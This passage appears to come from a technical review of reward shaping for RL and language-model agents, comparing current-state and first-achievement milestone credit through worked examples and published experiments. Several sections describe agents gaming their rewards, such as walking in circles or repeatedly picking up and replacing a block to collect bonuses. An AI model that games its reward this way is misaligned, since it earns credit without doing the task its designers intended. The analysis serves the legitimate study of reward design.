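With λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.2, so training can't favour a policy over one whose pass rate is 20 or more percentage points higher. With λ = 1, the limit would be 50 points. The bound requires only that the score lie between 0 and 1 and equal 1 after a pass. A milestone record scaled in the same way has the same bound, so either rule can change which policy is best if the agent keeps its credit.

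A limit of 20 points is reassuring for an agent that passes most of the time, but less so on the hard tasks for which designers want milestone rewards, where the agent may pass 5% of the time and the best available policy 15%.

Hu and colleagues add that any such distortion would show up in their pass rates. Their model trained with the potential did at least as well as the one trained on the final reward alone. This is evidence against a large drop in the overall pass rate, but an average over 18 tasks can't show whether the agent became too cautious on the few where caution matters.

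### A last step that could destroy everything

The best policy can differ between the two rules when finishing the task puts earlier work at risk. Suppose an agent has reached a potential of 0.8. It can either try one last move, which completes the task with probability p and otherwise destroys all its work, or stop, which counts as a failure. As in TEV, a pass earns 1 point and the potential has a weight of 0.25.

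With current-state credit, stopping earns 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Trying earns 1.25 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it is worth the risk only if

1.25p > 0.2, or p > 0.16

With first-achievement credit, the agent keeps its 0.2 even if the attempt destroys everything. Trying earns 1.25p + 0.2(1 − p), which is more than 0.2 for any p above 0. An agent rewarded only for passing would make the same choice, since stopping gives it no chance of passing. The table compares the rewards for an agent with a 10% chance of passing.

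| Training reward | Stop | Try, with p = 0.10 | Trying is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 0 | 0.10 | p > 0 |
| Current-state credit, kept at the end | 0.20 | 0.125 | p > 0.16 |
| First-achievement credit, kept at the end | 0.20 | 0.305 | p > 0 |
| Either rule with terminal potential zero | 0 | 0.10 | p > 0 |

In general, the current-state rule requires p to be above λΦ/(1 + λ). This threshold rises with progress, so the agent is most cautious when closest to finishing. As Φ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0.2, the same limit as in Hu and colleagues' bound.

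The threshold matters most early in training, when the agent is still bad at the last step. If it starts with a 5% chance of completing that step, it learns to stop under the current-state rule and gets no more practice. The first-achievement bonus lets it keep trying.

Whether this counts against the current-state rule depends on what incomplete work is worth. If the agent is practising in a disposable copy of a database and only a finished repair has any use, the caution is a mistake. If it is working on the only copy, destroying four-fifths of a repair is a real loss, which a pass/fail reward leaves out. The threshold of 0.16 is right if an intact but incomplete repair is worth 16% as much as a finished one and a destroyed one is worth nothing. A designer who knows the real value of an incomplete repair can choose λ to match it. The first-achievement bonus can't account for this loss at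 any weight, because it is the same whether the database is destroyed or intact.

### Group-relative training with the correction in place

For an agent trained by comparing whole attempts, the terminal correction doesn't change which policy is best, but it leaves the milestones with no effect. Without discounting, each attempt's total reward is its pass/fail reward minus λΦ(0). All attempts in a group start from the same state, so they share the same Φ(0), and subtracting the group's mean removes it, leaving only the pass/fail reward to affect the score. Under either rule, a failed attempt that reached nine milestones gets the same score as a failed attempt in its group that reached none.

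A corrected potential can still help Q-learning because it improves, from the start, the value estimates that Q-learning stores. GRPO stores no value estimates, so it doesn't get this benefit.

Crediting each turn separately doesn't restore the milestone signal. TEV credits a turn with all the reward from that turn to the end. If the terminal potential is zero, the milestone part of that sum would be −λΦ, where Φ is the potential just before the turn. Two failed attempts with potentials of 0.69 and 0.26 before their tenth turn would get about −0.17 and −0.07 for that turn, whatever the agent did in it. After the group's mean is subtracted, the attempt with more progress would have the lower score. These differences favour no particular action in the long run, but they add noise to training.

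If each action were credited only with its own immediate reward, as in ViStep-RL, an action that reaches a milestone would still get a positive reward. But the theorem is about total returns, so it doesn't cover a method that ignores later rewards. The correction would also do harm under such a method, because in a failed attempt the whole deduction would fall on whichever action ended the episode. An agent that had made good progress would then learn not to submit its work.

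## Tasks that require temporary losses, and recovery from accidental ones

The current-state rule penalizes the agent for every milestone it loses, even when it can't finish the task without losing one. For example, a programmer who adds a required parameter to a widely used function breaks all the code that calls it, and the tests fail until the programmer updates every call. A loss is necessary if every way of finishing from the agent's present state involves it, and accidental if the agent could have avoided it. Counting milestones doesn't distinguish the two, so a penalty meant for careless damage can also discourage a step that the task needs.

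### Three blocks on a table

Gerald Sussman described a puzzle, now called the Sussman anomaly, that defeated early planning programs. An agent moves three blocks one at a time, and its two goals are to have A on B and B on C. At the start, C sits on A, and B is on the table. A planner that starts with the first goal moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then can't put B on C without taking A off again.

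Take that trapped position as the starting state and make each goal a milestone worth 1. The agent can finish in three moves:

| Move | Goals in place afterwards | Current-state rule | First-achievement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to the table | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B onto C | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| A onto B | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | +1 | +1 |

The totals are equal, but the current-state rule penalizes a necessary move. The first-achievement bonus gives no reward for the move that completes the task, because A on B is already in the milestone record. Okudo and Yamada justify their record by assuming that an agent needs to achieve each subgoal only once, but in this task the agent needs to achieve A on B twice.

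The loss is necessary only from the trapped position. From the original start, the agent could move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B without losing anything. Neither rule steers it towards that order, since putting A on B too early earns +1 under both.

### Discounting and long detours

Without discounting, the current-state rule favours the detour over a whole episode, because the three moves earn +1 in total and standing still earns 0. Discounting weakens that preference, since the loss comes before the gains. If the designer discounts plain differences, the detour returns

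−1 + γ + γ²

which is above zero only if γ exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Few designers use a discount factor that low, but a longer detour needs a higher one. Suppose the agent gives up one milestone now and gains two together k steps later, for a return of −1 + 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the detour is worthwhile if k is at most 68. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 13 steps.

The correct discounted form, γΦ(t+1) − Φ(t), has no such threshold. The detour returns 2γ³ − 1, while standing still for three steps returns γ³ − 1, because the agent pays a small charge at each step for the milestone it holds. The detour is better by γ³ at any positive discount factor. (If the terminal potential is zero, both return −1 and the task's own reward decides.)

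Some designers want a temporary loss to cost something. *World Potential Model* (2026), which uses pretrained world knowledge to score progress, gives an example with three successive potentials and a weight ρ between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − ρ)(Φ₁ + ρΦ₂) + ρ²Φ₃

A run with potentials 1, 1, 1 scores 1. A run with potentials 1, 0, 1 scores 1 − ρ + ρ², so it loses ρ(1 − ρ) for the lapse even though it recovers fully. This penalty is sensible for an accident. But the formula can be rearranged as the starting potential plus the discounted sum of plain differences, with ρ as the discount factor, so it has the same threshold in the block puzzle. The detour's potentials of 0, 1 and 2 score ρ + ρ², which beats the score of 1 for standing still only if ρ is above 0.618.

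Even the correct form gives a negative reward for the first move of the detour. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) calls misleading guidance of this kind bad "advice" that the agent has to learn to overcome. The policy invariance theorem guarantees that the detour stays the best policy, but an agent that has never completed it has experienced only the penalty.

### When training credits only nearby rewards

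Training methods differ in how much later reward they credit to an action. The table shows the milestone credit for taking A off B under plain differences, assuming the agent then completes the puzzle.

| Rewards credited to the first move | Current-state rule | First-achievement bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward only | −1 | 0 |
| SWE-MILE's backward credit | −0.66 | +0.18 |
| All later rewards, with γ = 0.9 | +0.71 | +0.90 |
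| All later rewards, undiscounted | +1 | +1 |

With immediate credit alone, the current-state rule rewards the wrong move. In the trapped position, the agent can legally move A to the table, A onto C, or C onto A. The first two moves lose a milestone. The third loses none, so the agent would favour it, even though that leaves two blocks to remove from B instead of one.

SWE-MILE, the method for training coding agents, looks further ahead, but not far enough. Cui and colleagues credit each action with its own reward plus 0.2 × 0.9^k times the reward that arrives k steps later. For the first move, that gives

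−1 + 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ −0.66

If every later move gained a milestone, it would take eight of them to outweigh the initial loss.

Cui and colleagues introduced backward credit to reward the searching and reading that make a later edit possible, not to deal with temporary losses. Removing it lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 39.3% to 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The experiment supports backward credit in general, but it doesn't show whether backward credit helped the agent handle necessary losses.

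SWE-MILE also adds an outcome term to every action's credit, equal to the attempt's result minus the average result of the others in its group. This usually keeps the credit for the necessary move positive. Suppose the two goals were the two target tests of a bug-fixing task. Each would be worth 0.1, so undoing one would get about −0.066 before the outcome term is added. Groups contain 16 attempts, and training discards a group if they all pass or all fail. If every attempt finishes within its limits, a successful one therefore has an outcome term of at least 1/15, or about 0.067. The total credit for the necessary move is then still positive, though less than 0.001 in the worst case.

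That margin depends on the small weight given to tests. With five times the weight, the undoing would get −0.33, and training would discourage it even in a successful attempt if more than about two-thirds of the other attempts also succeeded. This may partly explain why heavy test weights reduced success in SWE-MILE.

The first-achievement bonus never gives the first move negative credit. Its weakness, which the other methods share, is that the last move earns no milestone credit, so the agent has to learn that move from the final reward.

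### Choosing milestones the agent doesn't have to give up

Both difficulties disappear if having A on B counts only when B is on C. The trapped position would have a potential of 0, and the three moves would earn 0, +1 and +1 under either rule. Putting A on B before B is on C would earn nothing. Hu and colleagues tie credit to prerequisites in this way, and Okudo and Yamada get the same result by counting subgoals only in the required order. Both methods require someone to know that order in advance.

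A potential can also measure the work that remains. Ye and colleagues do this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. A search program finds the length of the shortest solution from each position, and progress is the reduction in that length. In the block puzzle, this length would fall from 3 to 0, so taking A off B would earn +1 like the other two moves. This works for small puzzles, but no program can search every possible sequence of edits to a software project.

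The reward also depends on when the tests run. SWE-MILE's editing tool can apply one patch to several files at once. If the agent changes a function and all its callers in a single patch, the tests run only afterwards and show no loss. If it edits one file at a time, the first edit breaks tests and incurs a penalty. Immediate credit would therefore favour the single patch, even though the finished code is the same. A designer could avoid this by running the tests only after a group of related edits, but would then find it harder to tell which edit caused an accidental loss.

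### Repairing accidental damage

Coding agents often fix one test and break another. Suppose a program has to read dates from two customers, one that writes the day first and one that writes the month first. The agent makes the program read every date as day-first, then switches it to month-first, and finally makes it check which customer sent the date.

| Edit | Passing tests | Current-state rule | First-achievement bonus |
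|---|---|---|---|
| Reads day-first dates | Day-first | +1 | +1 |
| Switches to month-first | Month-first | 0 | +1 |
| Handles each customer separately | Both | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 |

After the second edit, the agent has collected every first-achievement bonus, although the program still fails for one customer. Only the final reward gives it a reason to make the third edit. The current-state rule gives no net reward for the second edit, which swaps one passing test for another, but it rewards the third edit for repairing the program. An advantage of the bonus is that it encourages the agent to find out how to pass the second test, which may help it write a version that passes both.

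If the final reward is easy to reach, it may be enough to teach the agent to repair what it breaks. It gives less guidance when the agent has several things to fix. Suppose an agent has broken three tests and has an independent 50% chance of repairing each one. It repairs all three in one attempt out of eight on average, so there is about a 34% chance that no attempt in a group of eight succeeds. In such a group, the first-achievement bonus and the final reward give no credit for repairing one or two tests, while the current-state rule gives +1 for each repaired test.

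This requires a score that includes the tests the agent might break. Hu and colleagues criticize two earlier rewards based on passing tests and assertions. They say these rewards cover only what the final tests check and have "no notion of regression".

*Good Robot!* (2019), an early treatment of accidental loss, gave the agent no chance to repair it. A robot learns to stack blocks and sometimes knocks the stack over while placing a new one. That action then earns zero reward, and during training the researchers reset the scene. This penalizes the mistake, because the robot loses the chance to build on its earlier work, but it also prevents the robot from earning anything by rebuilding the fallen stack. The same treatment would fail on tasks that require a temporary loss. If progress were measured by the number of goals in place, taking A off B would trigger a reset, and the agent could never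 finish from the trapped position.

### Undoing by rewinding

Ye and colleagues trained agents that can undo a series of actions at once by asking to rewind the environment to an earlier state. Before the rewind, the agent writes a short reflection on the branch it is abandoning, and it keeps this note when it continues.

During training, an action's return includes rewards only up to the next rewind, and the rewind itself earns 0. A reward earned before the rewind stays in the action's return even though the rewind undoes the progress. Losing a milestone by rewinding therefore carries no direct penalty, whereas taking A off B by hand carries a penalty of 1 under the current-state rule.

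Progress after the rewind counts towards the new actions and the reflection, but not towards the actions on the abandoned branch. The reflection's reward is

progress on the new branch − progress on the abandoned branch

In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, a branch's progress is the largest share of goal conditions met at any one moment. If the abandoned branch met at most one of four conditions at once and the new branch meets three, the reflection earns 0.5, even if the agent later undoes some of that work. Part of the credit for the actions themselves depends instead on the conditions that hold when the branch ends.

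This division gives agents little guidance on the decision to rewind. If two agents rewind from the same point to different earlier states, both requests get the same credit, even if one leads to success and the other wastes the attempt. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and propose future work on crediting the timing and target of a rewind based on what follows.

The paper that introduces ReTRAIL measures a form of recovery by comparing success with and without rewinding. The table shows results for ReTRAIL and for BEACON, which rewards milestones but ignores later losses. Each agent had one attempt, which ended at the first irreversible failure.

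| Task | ReTRAIL, no rewinding | ReTRAIL, rewinding allowed | BEACON, no rewinding | BEACON, rewinding allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 58.5% | 57.2% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 56.7% | 62.0% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

BEACON's small declines show that an agent doesn't automatically benefit from a rewind function. They are weak evidence about BEACON's milestone rewards, because ReTRAIL also trained with rewinding and reflection. A closer test changed only the reward for reflection, basing it on the new branch's progress without subtracting the abandoned branch's. Success with rewinding fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on Sokoban and from 63.5% to 60.9% on Minesweeper.

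All these figures measure the benefit of restoring an earlier state. They don't measure how often an agent repairs damage with ordinary actions, as a coding agent must if it can't go back to an earlier version. Rewinding also requires saved states or a task that the software can reset and replay exactly, and an agent that has overwritten the only copy of a database has neither.

### Failed attempts with good beginnings

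A potential could help with necessary losses if it estimated the chance of eventual success instead of counting goals. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, propose something close to this for groups of attempts that all fail. In one example, an agent must cool a mug and put it on a countertop. One attempt finds the mug and approaches the fridge, while the others pick up the wrong object or wander off.

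Their method, MVPO, groups similar states together and gives each group a potential that measures its viability, meaning whether the task still looks achievable from there. Before scaling, the potential is

weighted milestones + α × share of attempts that later succeed − β × frequency of loops

where α and β are positive weights. A step earns the discounted potential difference, so moving to a less promising state gives negative credit. MVPO uses this signal only where several visits to the same state lead to equal returns, and reduces its strength as the agent's success rate rises.

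The middle term could make the potential rise even when the agent has to undo a goal. Suppose, in a made-up version of the block puzzle, that each goal has a weight of 0.5 and α is 1. If 10% of attempts succeed from the trapped position and 70% succeed after the agent takes A off B, that move raises the potential from 0.6 to 0.7. But before any attempt has succeeded, the term is zero in both positions, so the same move lowers the potential from 0.5 to 0.

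Zhou and Li describe a different formula in their implementation details. It combines the average milestone progress that follows a visit with 0.2 times the difference between the share of visits after which progress improves and the share of visits that belong to loops. This formula can favour a necessary loss even before any attempt has succeeded, provided some failed attempts make progress after the loss.

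In WebShop, the simulated online shop, agents often have to lose a milestone temporarily. An agent that opens the wrong product has to return to the search results, so it loses the milestone for being on a product page. With the starting weights, going back lowers the milestone part of the first formula by 0.3. The second formula can reward going back if agents usually make more progress from the search results than from the wrong product.

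MVPO is less reliable at detecting accidental loss. It identifies ALFWorld milestones from words in the environment's messages, and counts any message containing "you put" as placing an object. Putting the mug in the wrong place can therefore register as progress. Placing starts with a weight of 0.5 and picking up the target with 0.2, although training adjusts these weights according to which milestones predict progress.

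MVPO also merges the states in a loop. This prevents the agent from gaining reward by repeating the loop, but it also removes almost all of the penalty for losing something and the reward for getting it back. In ALFWorld, the label for each state includes the step number, rounded down to a multiple of three, so a return to the same place counts as a loop only if it falls within the same block of three steps. Leaving at step 3 and returning at step 5 counts, but leaving at step 5 and returning at step 7 doesn't.

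With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MVPO succeeded on 91.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 70.3% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, a method that compares the later returns of attempts passing through the same state, succeeded on 86.7% and 65.0%. When Zhou and Li kept the potential at full strength throughout training, success on WebShop fell to 60.4%, below the 65.0% that GiGPO reached without a potential. They attribute this to noisy guidance late in training. Penalties for necessary steps, such as leaving the wrong product page, may have caused some of that noise, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The main results and ablations measure final success, not how often an agent regained a milestone after losing it.

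## What experiments comparing the rules have found

No published study appears to have run a fair test of the first-achievement bonus against the current-state rule. Such a test would train the same agent on the same milestones and change only how the reward works after a loss. The closest experiment compares the current-state rule with the best-total-so-far reward. Like the first-achievement bonus, this reward ignores losses, but it keeps a single record of the highest total.

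### Nine kinds of planning problem

Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, trained agents on nine sets of problems from a 2023 planning competition. In one set, Transport, the agent delivers packages by truck. Each problem has a list of goals, such as where each package must end up, and the agent solves it only when all the goals hold at once. An attempt ends when the agent solves the problem, reaches a dead end or uses up its 30 seconds.

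The training method was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which uses a critic and limits how far each update can change the policy. The network and settings stayed the same while the reward changed. Four of the rewards matter most here:

- The current-state rule pays the change in the number of goals that hold.
- The best-total-so-far reward pays only when that number beats its earlier maximum. The state includes the maximum, so the reward doesn't depend on anything missing from the state.
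- The terminal reward pays the number of goals that hold at the end, all on the last step.
- The heuristic potential adds a potential difference to the terminal reward, based on an estimate of how much work remains.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Problem set | Current-state rule | Best-total-so-far reward | Terminal reward | Heuristic potential |
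|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 71.4 ± 0.9 | 30.7 ± 5.1 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Blocks | 60.7 ± 5.3 | 50.5 ± 10.0 | 62.9 | 70.2 |
| Satellite | 68.9 ± 1.3 | 60.6 ± 12.7 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Spanner | 76.9 ± 2.2 | 74.1 ± 5.6 | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| Floortile | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ferry | 6.6 ± 0.3 | 6.0 ± 1.2 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Miconic | 12.5 ± 0.3 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Sokoban | 4.4 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
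| Rovers | 52.0 ± 3.8 | 53.4 ± 2.7 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Average | 39.5 ± 0.1 | 32.6 ± 1.3 | 40.4 | 41.6 |

The current-state rule beat the best-total-so-far reward by 6.9 percentage points on average, but two-thirds of that gap comes from Transport. Without Transport, the current-state rule averages 35.5% and the best-total-so-far reward averages 32.9%. The gaps in Blocks and Satellite are no larger than about one standard deviation of the best-total-so-far runs, so three runs are too few to show that they are real.

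In this experiment, the current-state rule, which spreads the reward over the steps, did about as well overall as the terminal reward. Telescoping helps to explain this result. Without discounting, the two totals differ only by the number of goals that hold at the start, which the agent can't change.

The heuristic potential did best on average, and its lead over the terminal reward was largest in Blocks. This is consistent with the Sussman anomaly, where an estimate of remaining work rewards a move that a count of goals penalizes. But Shuhailo and colleagues found that the heuristic potential often led to much longer solutions.

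### Does the gap come from lost goals?

In four of the problem sets, under their standard definitions, a goal can't be undone once it is met. Passengers in Miconic stay served, nuts in Spanner stay tightened, tiles in Floortile stay painted, and data sent by a vehicle in Rovers stays sent. The current-state rule and the best-total-so-far reward therefore give the same amount at every step in these sets. In the other five, the agent can undo at least some goals, for example by picking up a package it has already delivered.

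The next table averages the published results over these two groups and adds two more methods from the same experiment. One rewards the relative change, which is the change in the number of goals divided by the number before the step. The other, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), learns from comparisons between whole attempts and uses no rewards for individual steps.

| Training method | Four sets where goals stay true | Five sets where the agent can lose some goals |
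|---|---|---|
| Current-state rule | 35.9% | 42.4% |
| Best-total-so-far reward | 35.3% | 30.5% |
| Relative change | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| DPO | 36.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows fit the idea that penalizing losses helps. The rules did equally well where they give the same rewards, and the current-state rule did better where their rewards can differ. The relative-change reward also fits, because going from two goals to one gives −1/2 but going back to two gives +1, so each loop gains a net 1/2. Chen and colleagues proved that, among rewards of this kind, only potential differences rule out such loops.

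The DPO row weakens this reading, because DPO has no rule for lost goals yet shows the same pattern more strongly. Shuhailo and colleagues attribute its poor results to having too few attempts to learn from. The four sets where goals stay true may give similar scores under any training method, in which case the agreement between the two rules there means little.

Transport remains the best evidence that the treatment of losses matters, since its 41-point gap is far larger than the spread between runs. Suppose an agent has delivered four of five packages and then picks one up again. Under the current-state rule, it loses a point but can earn it back by redelivering the package. Under the best-total-so-far reward, it loses nothing and gets its next reward only when all five are in place. Shuhailo and colleagues explain the gap more generally, saying that the best-total-so-far reward favours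 local gains over solving the whole problem.

### A measure that suits one of the rules better

Shuhailo and colleagues define an attempt's quality by the best state it visits. The best-total-so-far reward matches that definition exactly, because its undiscounted total is the highest number of goals that held at once, minus the number that held at the start. Their results, however, count only solved problems, so an attempt that reaches nine of ten goals counts the same as one that reaches none. Agents trained with this reward may therefore have reached better partial solutions than the percentages suggest.

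The results also can't replace a test of the first-achievement bonus. An agent earns the maximum best-total-so-far reward only by having every goal in place at the same time, which solves the problem. It can collect every first-achievement bonus without solving the problem, for instance by undoing one goal each time it reaches another. But the first-achievement bonus also rewards an agent for reaching a new goal when it has to give up an old one. The first difference favors the best-total-so-far reward and the second favors the first-achievement bonus, and the experiment doesn't show which would matter more.

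Shuhailo and colleagues don't claim that their findings hold for reinforcement learning or planning in general. They tested agents on the same problems used in training, so the percentages measure how well agents learned those problems, not how well they would do on new ones.

### Stacks that fall over

Older evidence comes from the 2020 version of *Good Robot!*, the work on a robot that builds stacks and sometimes knocks them down. In simulation, the robot had to build either a stack or a row of four blocks. The baseline reward paid 1 point for each successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for a successful push, however often the robot repeated it. Three variants built on this:

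- The first paid nothing for an action that reduced the height of the stack or the length of the row.
- The second also multiplied each payment by the share of the task now complete.
- The third added discounted later rewards, but stopped at the next action that earned zero.

Each variant had two runs, and the table gives the range of their results. Efficiency is the smallest possible number of actions divided by the number the robot took.

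| Training reward | Stacks completed | Efficiency on stacks | Rows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2–13% | 1–2% | 0–13% |
| Nothing after a reversal | 90–95% | 8–23% | 94–98% |
| Also multiplied by progress | 98% | 38–52% | 96–98% |
| Later rewards added | 95–97% | 30–32% | 74–87% |

In one baseline run, the robot kept picking up an object and putting it down in the same place. Almost all its grasps succeeded, but it completed no tasks. Removing the reward for reversals greatly raised the completion rate. This isn't strong support for the current-state rule, because that rule subtracts the credit when progress is lost, while this change only gave no reward for the loss.

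Suppose the robot takes the top block off a stack of two and puts it back. In both the current-state rule and the first-achievement bonus below, each level of height is worth a quarter of a point.

| Reward | Takes the block off | Puts it back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Nothing after a reversal, scene left as it is | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Current-state rule | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
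| First-achievement bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the reward only halves what the robot gains from this loop. The experiment prevented the loop by resetting the scene after each reversal, so the robot never got to put the block back. The variant also rewards grasping a loose block, even though this adds nothing to the stack, while a potential based on height does not.

Like a potential difference, this reward gives less for an action that damages the stack than for one that extends it. The experiment changed the reward and the training scene together, and compared them with a baseline that rewarded repetition. A reward given once for each new height would also have removed the incentive to repeat, but the researchers didn't test one.

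### Sorting when the shortest route loses progress

The current-state rule did less well in a sorting experiment. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) describes models that learn to sort lists by swapping elements. One reward was the change in the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order, minus a small penalty per step. Models trained with it began to improve much sooner, but got stuck more easily on mediocre methods. Every model that outperformed quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, was trained without this reward.

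A likely reason is that sorting a list quickly can require temporary losses. For example, the list 3, 4, 1, 2 has two neighbouring pairs in order. The quickest way to sort it is to swap 3 with 1 and then 4 with 2. The first swap gives 1, 4, 3, 2, which has only one pair in order, so the agent loses a point. The second swap then earns two points. Swapping 4 with 2 first has the same effect. Together the swaps earn a net point before step penalties, but an agent that has not yet discovered the second swap only loses a point by making the first.

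This experiment compared using the rule to giving no added reward. A first-achievement bonus for each pair would not have penalized the first swap, but nobody tested whether it would have avoided the mediocre methods.

### Repeated bonuses for holding a key

In their grid-world experiments, Wang and colleagues had a language model write the reward code and then examined what went wrong. In one version of the task with a key, a door and a goal, the code gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point whether or not they brought it closer to the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

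In another case, a reward function improved over several revisions. The first version gave 0.2 once for picking up the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step while holding the key. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the success rate was 29%. The language model then removed the repeated reward and added a bonus for getting further to the right than at any earlier point in the episode, and success rose to 67%. After more revisions and a full training run of 3,000 episodes, it reached 99%.

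This sequence doesn't measure the benefit of rewarding milestones only once, because each revision changed several things and the last result came after six times as much training as each trial. A later prompt told the language model to prefer one-time milestone rewards. Reward functions written in a single attempt with that prompt averaged 79.2% success, compared with 58.3% for the original prompt, but the new prompt also explained the actions and observations in full.

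The failures match those in the boat-racing and cycling examples, which both main rules already avoid. Wang and colleagues did not run controlled tests comparing one-time bonuses with either repeated bonuses or a reward that falls when the agent drops the key.

### Experiments with language-model agents

No study of language-model agents from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only what happens to the reward when a milestone is lost. Several similar studies test one of the rules against something else.

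Some experiments compare rewarding an agent for the change in its progress score with giving it the score itself as a reward at every step. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), an agent rewarded with the score itself became more successful at first and then less so, while its total reward kept rising. The TEV and ViStep-RL experiments made similar comparisons. These comparisons can't show which of the two main rules works better, because neither rule rewards the agent for standing still, as giving it the score at every step does.

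Other studies compare one-time credit with no such credit. *StructRL* (2026) trained a robot-control model that takes images and language as input. With a reward for final success alone, the model's success rate was 41.3% on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. Rewarding each newly completed subtask raised the rate to 47.4%, and further changes to the size and prerequisites of these rewards raised it to 49.2%. None of the versions subtracted credit when the robot later undid a subtask.

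Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, give a failed attempt credit for steps that resemble those of a successful attempt at the same task. Each step of the successful attempt can earn credit only once. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method succeeded on 93.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with the 86.7% published for GiGPO, which it extends. Like StructRL, their method never subtracts credit, so the comparison supports partial credit but doesn't show which rule handles lost progress better.

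Other recent work also uses the once-only rule. *ERA* (2025) pays for each subgoal only the first time it is reached, and *Where to Look* (2026) pays an agent searching for a viewpoint only when it gets closer than ever before. The reward experiments in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* vary features other than the payment rule, such as whether milestone rewards shrink during training. The SWE-MILE experiments did not switch files or tests to the other rule either.

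### When the credit arrives

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these studies on the current-state rule. Its agents carry out requests across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off the others. Software reruns the task's acceptance checks after each turn, and the agent earns half the change in the share of checks that pass. A turn that undoes earlier work therefore gets a negative reward.

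The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the standard test set of AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, averaged over three training runs. Each column is for one model size.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final result only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, with final progress added to each attempt's score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
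| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| GiGPO, with the same progress rewards | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |

For any given attempt, the second and third methods produce the same total score, because the changes in progress add up to the difference between final and starting progress. ProCredit also gives each turn separate credit, which raised completion by between about 2 and 6 points. This result shows that crediting progress to the turn where it happens helps, but not that negative rewards for losses helped, since a method could also compute separate credit for each turn from a record of progress that never falls.

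In the last row, GiGPO received the same progress rewards but did much worse than plain GRPO with the largest model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to GiGPO's default discount factor of 0.95. A setting unrelated to lost milestones can therefore affect results more than the choice between the two rules is likely to.

The best reward can also depend on model size. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changed only the reward while training agents to plan trips. Of the rewards compared, one that moved from partial credit to pass or fail during training worked best for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but worst for one with 7 billion. All the rewards scored only the finished plan, so the experiment didn't test how to treat progress lost along the way.

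A small change to ProCredit would supply the missing test. One group of agents would be rewarded for the share of checks that pass now, and another for the share that have ever passed, with everything else fixed. The test would need tasks where agents often break what they have already done, because the two rules give the same credit when no passed check later fails.

Three runs would probably be too few. If results vary by about 3 points between runs, as several AppWorld results do, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a gap smaller than about 5 points would be hard to tell from chance.
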